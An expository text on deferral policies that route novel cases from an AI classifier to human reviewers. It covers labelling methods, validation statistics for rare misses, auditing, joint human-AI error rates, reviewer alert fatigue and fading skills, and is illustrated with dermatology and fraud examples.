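Once a system is receiving unfamiliar cases, even in a trial, those cases are better training material than stand-ins. But an unlabelled pool mixes new categories, which the model should learn to flag, with familiar categories in new conditions, which it should learn to classify. Bai, Zhang and Nowak report in *AHA* (2024) that when outlier exposure treated the whole pool as outliers, accuracy on noisy photographs of familiar objects fell from 75% to between 38% and 45%.

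To separate the two, AHA asks people to label a small number of cases. It first uses an existing detector to rank the pool from most familiar to most unusual. It then uses half the labels to search for the point in the ranking where new categories become as common as known ones. To do this, it repeatedly picks a random case from a range, asks a person to label it, and narrows the range. It uses the other half on the cases nearest to that point, in equal numbers on each side. Finally, it retrains the classifier with the labelled cases from known categories, and the detector with those from new ones.

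Labelling the most unusual cases first may seem more natural, but the detector already flags most of those correctly. With 500 labels, that approach found 413 images from new categories and only 87 familiar objects in new conditions. AHA found 264 and 219, and the other 17 were ordinary familiar images. Bai and colleagues compared the two approaches on photographs of everyday objects, with pictures of textures as the new category:

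| Labels | Textures missed, most unusual first | Textures missed, AHA | Accuracy on noisy photographs, most unusual first | Accuracy on noisy photographs, AHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6% | 14.8% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| 500 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| 2,000 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 89.9% | 90.5% |

Most of the benefit may come from having some labels, however the images are chosen. In a related test, an earlier method that used the same kind of pool without human labels missed 37.2% of the textures. Labelling 1,000 images at random reduced this to 9.5%, and AHA's selection reduced it to 5.6%. A team that finds the search too complicated could start by labelling a random sample.

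New categories were common in these pools, though, making up 30% of the pool in the table and 10% in the related test. In the running example, only 100 of 100,000 cases are novel, so labelling 1,000 random cases would turn up about one. AHA searches for the point in the ranking where new categories are as common as known ones, and that point might not exist here. Bai and colleagues also assume that the person always labels correctly. They tested the detector on the same kind of novelty that was in the pool, so the results may not carry over to other kinds.

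The distinction between hard and novel cases also matters for the budget. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) argues that having an investigator examine a case so that the model can learn from it makes sense only if more data would reduce the uncertainty.

### When asking a person makes things worse

All these methods make a novel case more likely to reach a person. A detector's flag means that the model lacks relevant data, but it doesn't show whether the person has any. Many flags are also false alarms on cases that the model handles well.

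In the running example, the model's signal catches 70 novel cases and raises 4,995 false alarms. The model is right on 95% of familiar cases and on none of the novel ones. Suppose the person is right on 90% of familiar cases and on 26% of novel ones, which was the dermatologists' rate on unseen skin conditions.

| Flagged cases | Right if the model decides | Right if the person decides |
|---|---|---|
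| 4,995 familiar | 4,745 | 4,496 |
| 70 novel | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 4,745 | 4,514 |

Deferring every flagged case loses 231 correct answers and lowers the team's accuracy over the whole stream from 94.9% to 94.7%. Even if a person got all 70 novel cases right, deferral would lower accuracy if that person were more than 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the model on the false alarms.

Accuracy counts all errors equally. Deferring every flagged case would still be worthwhile if an error on a novel case did more than about 14 times as much harm as one on a familiar case. The false alarms may also be harder than average for the model, which would reduce or reverse the model's lead over the person. Because false alarms are familiar cases, the team can test both the person and the model on them before deployment. If the person does worse, reviewers could return to the model any flagged case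 they recognise as ordinary.

### When neither can decide

For a case that is new to both the person and the model, the most useful step may be to get more information, such as a tissue sample or the patient's surgical history. *A2C* (2024) adds a stage to deferral in which the person and the AI explore the case together if the person is also unsure. The evidence for it comes from a simulated environment.

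Another option is to consult a specialist, but someone has to choose the right one. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a method that narrows a case to a set of plausible labels, then picks the expert who best distinguishes those labels. The method needs no retraining when experts join or leave. But for a scar, every label in the set would be wrong, and an expert at distinguishing two cancers might not help.

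*Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* includes a scheme in which a non-expert gives an opinion when the AI is uncertain, and an expert makes the decision when the two disagree. This saves the expert's time, but the expert never sees cases where the AI and the non-expert make the same mistake.

A specialist trained on similar cases may not help either. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), a simulated robot could hand control to programs trained for a torso three or five times its normal weight. When the torso was twice its normal weight, the robot handed control to these specialists 70% of the time, and the average score fell from 40.1 to 35.9. The drop is small compared with the variation in the scores, so the specialists may have done no harm, but they showed no sign of helping.

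The deferral policy can also be unsure whether a handover would help. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the policy keep both options open instead of forcing a choice, which should help most when the choice between deferring and not deferring is close. An earlier version of the work tested two responses to cases where both options remain open, abstaining and making a consensus prediction. On a novel case, however, the policy's measure of its own uncertainty may be as unreliable as its other estimates.

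A reversible action can be a good choice when nobody can estimate the probabilities. Suppose a payment firm loses 100 by approving a fraudulent purchase and 10 by refusing a genuine one. It should refuse if the chance of fraud is above about 9%, but for a new kind of purchase it can't tell whether the chance is above or below that. If the firm can also hold the payment and telephone the customer, at a cost of 2, and the call establishes whether the purchase is genuine, then holding is the cheapest option for any chance of fraud between 2% and 80%. The firm then needs only a very rough estimate.

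Delay works the same way if waiting does little harm and will reveal something. The driverless car in Austin had already stopped for the school bus when it sent its question to the assistant. If it had stayed there until the bus folded its stop arms, the assistant's wrong answer would not have mattered. In intensive care, a patient may get worse during a delay, so staff may have to start a treatment that is reasonably safe under several diagnoses before they know which is right.

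## Validating a deferral policy when novel cases are rare

Before relying on a deferral policy, a team needs evidence that novel cases will reach someone who can decide them. A test in which the policy missed none may look like good evidence, but its strength depends on how many novel cases it contained. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent novel cases is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

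m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because (1 − m)^n is close to e^(−mn), which is 0.05 when mn is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom claimed to have had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

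Showing that a miss rate is below 5% therefore takes 59 novel cases without a miss. If one case in a thousand is novel, as in the running example, the team has to search about 59,000 cases to find them. One person reviewing 200 cases a day would need 295 working days, and would have to recognise the novel cases on sight.

Even a policy with a true miss rate of 1% has about a 45% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 59 cases. If the team allows one miss, it needs 93 cases to support the same claim. A policy that misses 30% of novel cases, like the model in the running example, will fail almost at once, and the team then needs to estimate its miss rate. With 18 misses in 59 cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 20% to 43%.

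A short trial on routine cases provides very little evidence about how a deferral policy handles novel ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through a similar problem for tests that try to provoke harmful output from a model. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 trials, the chance of seeing none in 520 trials is 59%. If it occurs half as often, the chance is 77%, so a clean result is only slightly more likely from the safer system. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

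### Counting kinds instead of cases

Suppose a policy flags all 590 photographs of scars in a test. The upper bound on its miss rate is 0.5%, but only for scars, and it might still miss every infection. According to Kaur, a test result applies to real use only if the test has enough cases, the cases represent those the system will meet, and the success carries over to cases unlike the ones tested. The 3/n rule addresses only the number of cases.

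The team can get a more realistic figure by counting kinds of case instead of individual cases. It first decides what counts as detecting a kind, such as flagging at least 90% of its cases. If the policy detects all ten kinds that the team kept out of training, the same formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of new kinds it misses. Reducing the bound to 5% takes 59 kinds, which few teams have. The share of novel cases missed could be much higher than the share of kinds if the missed kinds are common.

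The bound can look better or worse depending on what a team counts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI, reports a check that raised no false signals on 20 physical components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-signal rate. Dividing the same results by operating regime gives 54 units and a bound of 5.4%. The paper rightly treats the second figure as only descriptive, because several of the 54 units involve the same component. It also says that neither figure is a guarantee for classes of component outside the test.

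A bound on the share of kinds of novel case that a policy misses assumes that the tested kinds are a random sample of those that will occur. They rarely are, because a team can test only kinds that someone has already recognised and collected. Unrecognised kinds are probably harder to detect. A larger test doesn't remove this bias, but asking someone outside the design team to choose the kinds may reduce it.

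### Estimating how much novelty to expect

To plan a test, a team needs a rough idea of how often novel cases arrive. It can estimate this from past cases with a formula that Alan Turing devised while working on the Enigma code and I. J. Good published in 1953. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, give it as

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n,

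where n is the number of past cases and N₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. To see why this works, imagine removing one past case at random. Its kind will be missing from the remaining cases only if it occurred once. N₁/n is therefore the share of past cases that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

Suppose a clinic trained its model on 20,000 lesions, in which 20 conditions occur exactly once and 8 occur exactly twice. The estimate is 20/20,000, or 0.1%, which would mean about 100 novel cases in the next 100,000. One of the 95% intervals that Chang and colleagues compare is

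(N₁ ± 1.96 √(N₁ + 2N₂)) / n,

where N₂ is the number of kinds that occur twice. Here it gives 0.04% to 0.16%, or roughly 40 to 160 novel cases. The estimator also covers kinds that are nearly absent from the training data. The chance that the next case belongs to a kind seen exactly once is about 2N₂/n, or 0.08%. Counting these as novel too would nearly double the expected number.

The share of cases that count as rare depends heavily on how finely the team divides cases into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) sorted 1,533 short recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44 kinds, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. The share of recordings belonging to kinds with few examples rose, even though the recordings were the same each time. In hospital data, about 95% of admissions had a main diagnosis with fewer than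 five examples, but there were only 275 admissions, so most diagnoses were bound to be rare.

For data without predefined categories, such as photographs, *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) uses the share of cases that lie farther than a distance r from every other case. This avoids having to define categories, but someone still has to choose r.

A practical way to define a novel case is by what the team would do about it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a failure as new if the developer's existing fixes would not prevent it. For deferral, scars on the arm and on the leg could count as one kind of case if the policy handles both the same way.

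Their experiment also shows that new kinds of failure can keep appearing for a long time. They sorted the failures in about 5,000 real sessions of AI coding agents into 538 kinds. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15% at the start and still a little below 10% after 3,000 sessions.

A team that recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every batch of a long test, and stops as soon as the bound looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. The bound that Li, Hays and colleagues developed in the same paper remains valid no matter when the team stops.

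All these estimates depend on future cases coming from the same stream as past ones, so they can't account for a type of fraud that nobody has invented yet. They also need correct labels. If the clinic's records contain the model's diagnoses, they will list scars as cancers, and N₁ will be too low.

### Holding out categories, sites and periods

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), from Google, is an early example of a careful test with held-out categories. It builds on an earlier system that recognised 26 common skin conditions, which made up about 80% of the cases in its dataset. Hundreds of other conditions, each too rare to learn separately, made up the remaining 20%. At that rate, a team could expect to find 59 novel cases in a total of about 295.

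The researchers had 199 rare conditions, some with a single case. They put 68 in the training set as examples of "something else", 66 in a validation set for tuning, and 65 in the final test. No condition appeared in more than one set, so they tuned the system on one group of unseen conditions and scored it on another. The separation mattered because tuning had large effects. Raising one weight in the training loss from 0.1 to 1 lowered the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.713, and accuracy on the common conditions from 74.0% to 50.5%.

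The best single method gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own class and used their combined probability as the novelty score. Its AUROC was 0.794, compared with 0.756 for one shared "something else" class and 0.721 for the top class probability. Even with this improvement, a random common condition would get a higher novelty score than a random unseen one about a fifth of the time. More recently, *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still reports an AUROC of 0.733 on another collection of skin images, although different image sets make the figures hard to compare.

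Rare conditions made up 44% of the final test, about twice their share of the original cases. This doesn't bias the AUROC, but it would make the flags look much more reliable than they would be in use. Dermatologists had diagnosed all of these conditions, so the test can't show how a team handles a condition that is new to the doctor too.

A team can test new conditions, rather than new categories, by holding out whole sites or devices. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024) used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 20 centres and 21 ultrasound systems. They ran one test on two held-out hospitals and another on 15 held-out devices. A random split would have put images from every hospital in both the training and test sets, which would have hidden any difficulty with new hospitals.

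Testing the policy on a later period comes closest to real use. The team trains it only on cases from before a certain date and tests it on everything after. The test then includes novel cases in their natural proportions, including kinds nobody thought to look for. But if one case in a thousand is novel, 50,000 later cases would include only about 50, and someone would have to find them. Even if the policy caught all 50, that would be too few to show a miss rate below 5%.

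### Planting cases and staging drills

Held-out data can test a model, but people behave differently in a test session than on a normal working day. One solution is to plant known cases in their ordinary work. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns whether the threat was artificial. The hospital study that mixed 50 mammograms with cancer into nine months of routine screening used a similar design.

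Planted cases can make people look better at noticing novelty than they are, partly because planting makes novel cases more common, and people are less likely to miss common things. A reviewer who sees 4,000 cases a month would normally meet about four novel ones. Planting another 59 that month would raise their frequency from 0.1% to about 1.6%. Spreading the 59 over a year of 50,000 cases would keep it near 0.2%, but the test would take a year instead of a month.

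Designers plant test cases they already recognise as strange, and reviewers may come to know the images. Using new cases in each round helps with the reviewers' familiarity, but designers are still choosing cases they recognise as strange. Telling reviewers about each planted case straight away may also improve their performance, which is good for training but makes the measurement less typical of ordinary work.

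Planting can have the opposite bias when a case is novel because information is missing. A photograph planted in a dermatologist's queue comes without a patient who could mention the removed mole, so the dermatologist may miss a case that would have been easy in the clinic.

A staged drill includes the context around a novel case. For example, a volunteer with a scar could visit the clinic, an employee of a payment firm could make a new kind of purchase, or a car company could park a school bus with its lights flashing on a closed road. The team follows the case from the first signal to the final decision and measures how long it takes. This tests whether the case reaches the right person in time, which a file of photographs can't do.

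Drills are expensive, so there will be few of them, and ten successes still leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. A few drills can still be informative if good arrangements usually pass them and bad ones usually fail. In Kaur's example, an unsafe system fails a procedure 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, so the safe system is nine times as likely to pass a single trial. It would take about 4,400 of the passive trials described earlier, in which the systems fail once in 1,000 or once in 2,000, to get equally strong evidence. The 90% and 10% are only illustrations, though, and a team seldom knows how often a bad arrangement would pass its drill.

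### Auditing the cases that nobody deferred

Once the policy is in trial use, the deferred cases are the easiest to check because a person has already looked at them. Checking only these cases causes verification bias. The same bias affects medical tests when only patients who test positive have a biopsy. The cancers that the test missed are never recorded, so the test seems to miss none.

In the running example, the model's signal leads to 5,065 deferrals, of which 70 are novel cases. The other 94,935 cases include 30 novel ones, all of which the model answers wrongly. A team that checks only deferrals will find the 70 and conclude that the policy caught every novel case, when it missed 30% of them.

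The remedy is to check a random sample of the undeferred cases too, but a small sample is not enough. An audit of 1,000 has a 73% chance of including none of the 30 missed novel cases. If it found none, the share of undeferred cases that were novel could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 284 cases, and the policy's miss rate could be as high as 80%.

If the team instead audits one undeferred case in ten, it will check about 9,500 cases, which is 47 days' work for one person, and should find about three missed cases. Each represents ten, so the estimate is 30 missed cases in total. The 95% interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to 6 to 88 missed cases and a miss rate of 8% to 56%. That range is still very wide, but it excludes a miss rate of zero.

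The team can do better by auditing suspicious cases more often. Suppose a second detector, not used by the policy, picks out the 5,000 strangest undeferred cases, and 25 of the 30 missed cases are among them. Auditing 40% of that group and 5% of the rest takes about 6,500 checks and finds about ten missed cases. To estimate the total number missed, the team counts each one found in the strange group as 2.5 and each one found elsewhere as 20. Dropping the 5% audit would eliminate most of the checks, but the team could learn nothing about cases that neither detector flags.

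Li, Hays and colleagues make a minimum audit probability a condition of their guarantee for the same reason. In one version of their method, a cheap automated judge labels every session, and a random audit corrects its mistakes. For a session with audit probability π, the corrected value is

judge's label + (true label − judge's label) / π

if the audit includes the session, and just the judge's label if it doesn't. On average the corrections cancel the judge's errors. In their test, reaching an upper bound of 10% took an average of 896 checked labels, compared with 3,045 when every session had one. However, it also took 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. For a deferral policy this is often a good trade, because cases arrive anyway and checking them is the expensive part.

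An audit can find only the novel cases that the person or test checking them can recognise. In the running example, if the person's misses correlate with the model's at a φ of 0.41, the person would recognise only 9 of the model's 30 missed cases. An ordinary reviewer who audited one case in ten would then find about one novel case instead of three, and the team would think the policy much better than it is. Auditors therefore need information that the model and the usual reviewers lacked, such as a tissue sample, the surgical records or the patient's later outcome. They should also form a judgment before they see the model's answer.

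### What conformal guarantees cover

A supplier may offer a mathematical guarantee in place of some of this testing. The guarantee for conformal p-values limits false alarms, not misses, so anyone who quotes a "95% guarantee" in a validation report should state which of these errors it covers.

Even the limit on false alarms holds only on average across reference sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that all the p-values depend on the same set of reference cases. If those cases have unusually low novelty scores, every later case will look slightly more novel than it should. With 999 reference cases and a permitted false alarm rate of 1%, a clinic's actual rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%, or 480 to 1,700 false alarms over 99,900 familiar cases. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter limit that holds, with high probability, for the particular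 reference set a team has drawn.

Other conformal guarantees concern the team's answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a person lists the plausible answers and the AI removes some and adds others. One guarantee limits how often the AI removes the correct answer from the person's list. Another ensures that the AI usually adds the correct answer when the person left it out. These guarantees are closer to what a team wants to know because they describe how each side makes up for the other's mistakes.

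But a dermatologist who suspects a scar can't list it if it isn't one of the system's eight conditions. The guarantees are also averages over many cases, so a system with a 5% failure limit could fail on every novel case in the running example and still stay within that limit.

The basic version also requires future cases to resemble the reference cases, which Noorani and colleagues call a fragile assumption in practice. One reason is that people change the lists they write as they learn what the AI is good at. A second version adjusts to such changes as it runs, but it needs the correct answer after every case, which a team can't supply if it finds out only what happened to its deferred cases.

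### Scoring the whole team

A policy can pass all its tests as a detector and still make the team's decisions worse. The model described earlier answers 800 of 1,000 cases with 24 errors, so its selective risk is 3%. That figure excludes the 200 cases it defers. If the model would have got 50 of those wrong and the person who receives them gets 60 wrong, the team's error rate is 8.4%, compared with 7.4% for the model alone.

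Konuk and colleagues propose scoring every final decision, whoever made it:

joint risk = (model's errors on cases it keeps + people's errors on deferred cases) / all cases.

They calculate this for every possible share of deferred cases. Joint risk is usually lowest at an intermediate share, and sending more cases to people beyond that point does harm. Judged on selective risk alone, a model with a useful confidence signal seems to improve the more it abstains, so answering almost nothing appears to be the best policy.

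Their data suit the purpose unusually well because about 14 doctors had assessed each patient's images, and laboratory examination of the tumours provided the correct answers. At the best share of deferrals, the combined systems did better than the doctors or the AI alone, at both familiar and new hospitals. On images from new devices, their F1 score, which balances missed cancers against false alarms, was about 4% higher than that of the doctors or the AI, and they used 75% less of the doctors' time.

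In unfamiliar settings, the AI alone lost its advantage over the doctors, and the team did best when it deferred more cases. Konuk and colleagues therefore warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital, and recommend collecting data there to reset it. Their headline results use the share of deferrals that worked best on the test data, which a working team could not know in advance. A fairer test would fix the threshold before using the test data. The tumours were also of familiar types, so the results are better evidence about new hospitals and machines than about new diseases.

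How a scoring scheme treats abstentions can matter as much as the data. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022), a summary of Google's work on skin conditions, sets a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis, 0.5 for abstaining on a common condition and 0 for abstaining on a rare one. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but using it to score a team would assume that every rare condition is handled correctly once the model abstains.

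Novel cases need their own joint score because they are too few to affect the total. In the running example, a report that gave only the detection rate would show 70%, although the dermatologist would decide only about 18 of the 100 cases correctly.

### What a validation report should contain

Someone deciding whether to put the policy into use should be able to find the following in the report:

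- The definition of a kind of case, and a list of the kinds that the team believes were absent from the training data, with its reasons.
- The expected rate of novel cases, its confidence interval, and the source of the labels behind it.
- The number of novel cases and the number of kinds in each test, the misses for each kind, and an upper bound for both counts.
- The thresholds, the date on which the team fixed them, and the held-out kinds it used for tuning and for the final score.
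- False alarm rates on familiar cases, with hard ones shown separately, and the number of flags per day that these rates imply.
- How often planted cases appeared, who chose them, and whether reviewers knew about them or had already seen the model's answer.
- The number of undeferred cases audited, each group's chance of selection, how the auditors established the correct answer, and the estimated number of missed novel cases.
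- Joint error rates at the chosen share of deferrals, beside those of the model alone and people alone, for familiar and novel cases separately. If some errors do much more harm than others, the report should give the weights.
- The wording of any statistical guarantee, and the changes that would end it, such as a new camera.
- The kinds of novelty that the team did not test. Facts missing from the model's input will often be among them.

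## Running the handover: messages, workload and monitoring

After the trigger, a case reaches a person with some message attached, and that message can change how well the person decides. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of the message with people judging whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers chose images that a model would defer, and the model was right on exactly half of them. Each of 198 people recruited online judged 80 images, 20 with each version.

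| Accuracy on deferred images | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Note that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two figures on the right follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Overall, the note raised accuracy by 3 percentage points and the prediction lowered it by 2.4. The researchers believe the note made people concentrate harder because it suggested the image was difficult, but they did not measure how long people took.

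Showing the prediction did harm because people and the model found the same images hard. Seeing it raised people's accuracy by only 5.1 points on images the model got right, because most people already gave the same answer. It lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong, where people were close to guessing. If those effects held elsewhere, showing the prediction would help only when the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases, and a model with no category for scars gets every scar wrong.

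These were hard images of familiar animals, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern will appear with other data or more expert reviewers. Two specialists who took the same test did benefit from the note. The experiment also shows that a person's ordinary record can be misleading. Volunteers who had labelled Serengeti images earlier were right about 96% of the time, so a team that took q from their records would have greatly overestimated accuracy on the deferred images.

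### A message for a suspected novel case

When a case may be novel, the reason for the deferral also matters. A reviewer who knows that the model scored two diagnoses about equally will compare those two, while one who knows that the photograph is unlike the training data has reason to consider other diagnoses. A message about the scar might read: "The software has not diagnosed this lesion. The photograph looks unlike those of the eight conditions it was trained on, though most photographs flagged for this reason turn out to be ordinary. Has anyone operated on this spot?"

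The eight conditions should appear in a list beside the photograph. The caution about ordinary photographs is included because only 1 in 72 of the model's flags in the running example is a real novel case. The question about surgery covers a fact that the photograph may not show. The reply options should include "none of these", "can't tell", and a way to order a tissue sample. For a question like the one the driverless car sent in Austin, the options should include "can't tell, stay where you are".

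The message should leave out the model's suggested diagnosis and its probability. The reviewer can see them after recording an opinion, and a disagreement is then a reason to look at the case again. This order also keeps the reviewer's errors from becoming more like the model's, which happened when people saw a language model's candidate answers first.

### How a queue changes the threshold

Bondi and colleagues set their system to defer 1% of images. They estimate that this would cut the number people have to check each month from 109,000 to about 1,000, which would take at most three hours. Few teams have such a light load, and when reviewers run short of time, the threshold for deferring has to change.

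The team rule defers a case when q − a > p, where a is the penalty for asking. Suppose 150 cases pass this test one day at a = 0.05, but reviewers have time for only 60. The best choice is to rank the cases by q − p and defer the top 60. If q − p is 0.12 for the 60th case, the shortage of reviewer time has in effect raised a to about 0.12 for that day.

When there are several reviewers, planning a whole batch at once also helps. Suppose two analysts have time for one case each. The first would be right on case A with probability 0.95 and on case B with probability 0.90. The second would be right on case A with probability 0.90 and on case B with probability 0.60. Giving case A to the first analyst, who is better at it, leaves case B to the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions, while swapping the cases raises that to 1.80.

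*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that plans assignments by batch. It takes each analyst's capacity as an input on the day, so a team can change its rota without retraining the system. In tests on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In five of six scenarios, it did better than an older method that assigns cases one at a time. In the sixth, it did not clearly beat random assignment. The system also estimated the analysts' accuracy differently from the older method, so planning by batch may explain only part of the gain.

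Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the cost of waiting. Each deferral can delay later ones, so the policy should defer an answer only if its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of review + cost of the extra waiting) / cost of an error.

In their experiments, an error cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting case cost 0.03 per round. The expert had a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. For the last case of a run, these values give a threshold of 69% if no cases are waiting, 35% if four are waiting and 9% if seven are. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would therefore go to the expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when four cases are waiting. Once the queue is full, the model has to answer every new case itself.

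Ranking cases for review by q − p is reasonable for hard cases with known odds but dangerous for novel ones. If the model is 95% confident about a scar, that case will rank near the bottom and be among the first to go unreviewed when reviewers are busy. To protect suspected novel cases, a team can reserve some review time for them each day and, when that time runs out, hold those that can safely wait.

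### Learning only from deferred cases

The system that Saketos and colleagues describe has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, but it receives feedback on an answer only if it defers the case, and only after the expert gets to it. This is the verification bias described earlier, and here it can reinforce itself. If the model happens to be right on the first few cases at some level, a simple learning algorithm will treat that level as safe, stop deferring cases at that level and never receive the evidence that would correct the mistake.

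Their remedy is to act on a cautious estimate of accuracy. Three right answers out of three suggest an accuracy of 100%, but an ordinary 95% lower bound is only 37%. After 20 right answers out of 20, the bound rises to 86%. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has enough evidence to stop. On a set of medical questions, when small language models gave the same answer 20 times out of 20, that answer was right only 68% to 79% of the time. A policy that treated such agreement as accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of a version of the cautious method.

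The method assumes that the experts are always right and that cases keep coming from the same distribution. Once it stops deferring cases at a given confidence level, a new type of question that the model answers wrongly at that level will go unnoticed, so random audits of undeferred cases are still necessary.

### Reviewers who stop believing the alarm

Frequent false alarms can make people ignore the real ones. In a laboratory experiment that James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton published in 1995, people worked on a main task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About nine in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. If 1 in 72 novelty flags is real, a reviewer who responded this way would take about 1.4% of them seriously. If the reviewer chose those at random, only about one of the 70 novel cases the model catches would get proper attention.

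Similarly, Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017, using clinical records, that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, and visits with many reminders may also involve sicker patients and less time, which could explain some of the drop.

Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alarms. Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings did not ignore more true ones or respond to them more slowly. They could see the aircraft for themselves and had often acted before the warning. The 45% false alarm rate was also much lower than 71 in 72.

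With deferral, the effect may be hard to see, because reviewers who don't believe a flag must still decide the case and can treat it as ordinary. Asking them to record whether each flagged case looks new makes this visible, since a reviewer who always answers "no" has probably stopped considering the question.

If the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1% and the model still caught 70 novel cases, 1 flag in 15 would be real, but a stricter threshold usually catches fewer novel cases. Teams can avoid that trade-off by labeling hard cases differently from suspected novel ones, so that the many false alarms about difficulty don't lead people to distrust warnings about novelty.

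### Reviewers who get tired, and reviewers who are new

A reviewer's accuracy can change within a morning. Mou and Wynn cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% early in the morning to 72% late in the morning. Mou and Wynn's own deferral policy accounts for the time and for whether the person's recent decisions were right. When they tested it on the real answers of three people who had labelled photographs, it raised the team's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a policy that ignored time. The 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

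Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all feedback about recent decisions lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A team could therefore start with a simple rule, such as sending people fewer borderline cases late in a shift. Feedback became more useful when a person departed from their usual pattern, but a system that rarely defers receives little feedback and can't detect when someone has recovered. Mou and Wynn suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could use records of these patterns to monitor workers, and recommend using them only to decide when to defer.

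*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for settings where the available experts change over time. It usually takes the action that looks best, but in a small share of cases it picks an action at random to learn about the alternatives. The random choices include the possible answers themselves, such as a diagnosis, so a hospital would want to randomise only who decides.

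*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a new colleague a short set of warm-up cases with known answers. The policy learns from many experts how to estimate one person's strengths from such a set, giving more weight to warm-up cases that resemble the current one. In tests with simulated experts and sets of 50 to 140 images, this helped most when the experts differed widely.

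Without a warm-up set, Tailor and colleagues' system decided nearly 99% of the cases without deferring. They call this safe because the system has no information about the person. Not deferring would be unsafe for a scar, which the model is certain to get wrong. A warm-up set of familiar lesions also can't show how well the newcomer handles unfamiliar ones, so it should include some of the novel cases the team has collected.

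Deferral can also distort a reviewer's record. Alves and colleagues point out that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then appear to be getting worse. They recommend occasionally giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, to allow a fair comparison and supply fresh data for the policy.

### Skills that fade

Working with AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need when it fails. The most discussed evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The researchers compared examinations that doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage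 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, so a change in patients or workload could explain some or all of the drop. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used it. That is also below the earlier rate without AI, even though trials have generally found that such systems increase detection, so something besides lost skill may have changed.

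Still, the possibility is serious enough to plan for. These doctors are familiar with adenomas, and they would have even fewer chances to regain lost skill at noticing rarer things. Regularly giving reviewers a random sample of cases without the model's output would keep them in practice and show whether their unaided accuracy is falling.

### Reports from staff and alarms from software

Some changes are easier for staff to notice than for software. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, provides a checklist for hospitals that covers changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. For nearly every item, the checklist assigns front-line clinicians to flag what they see and a committee to monitor the models and investigate the flags.

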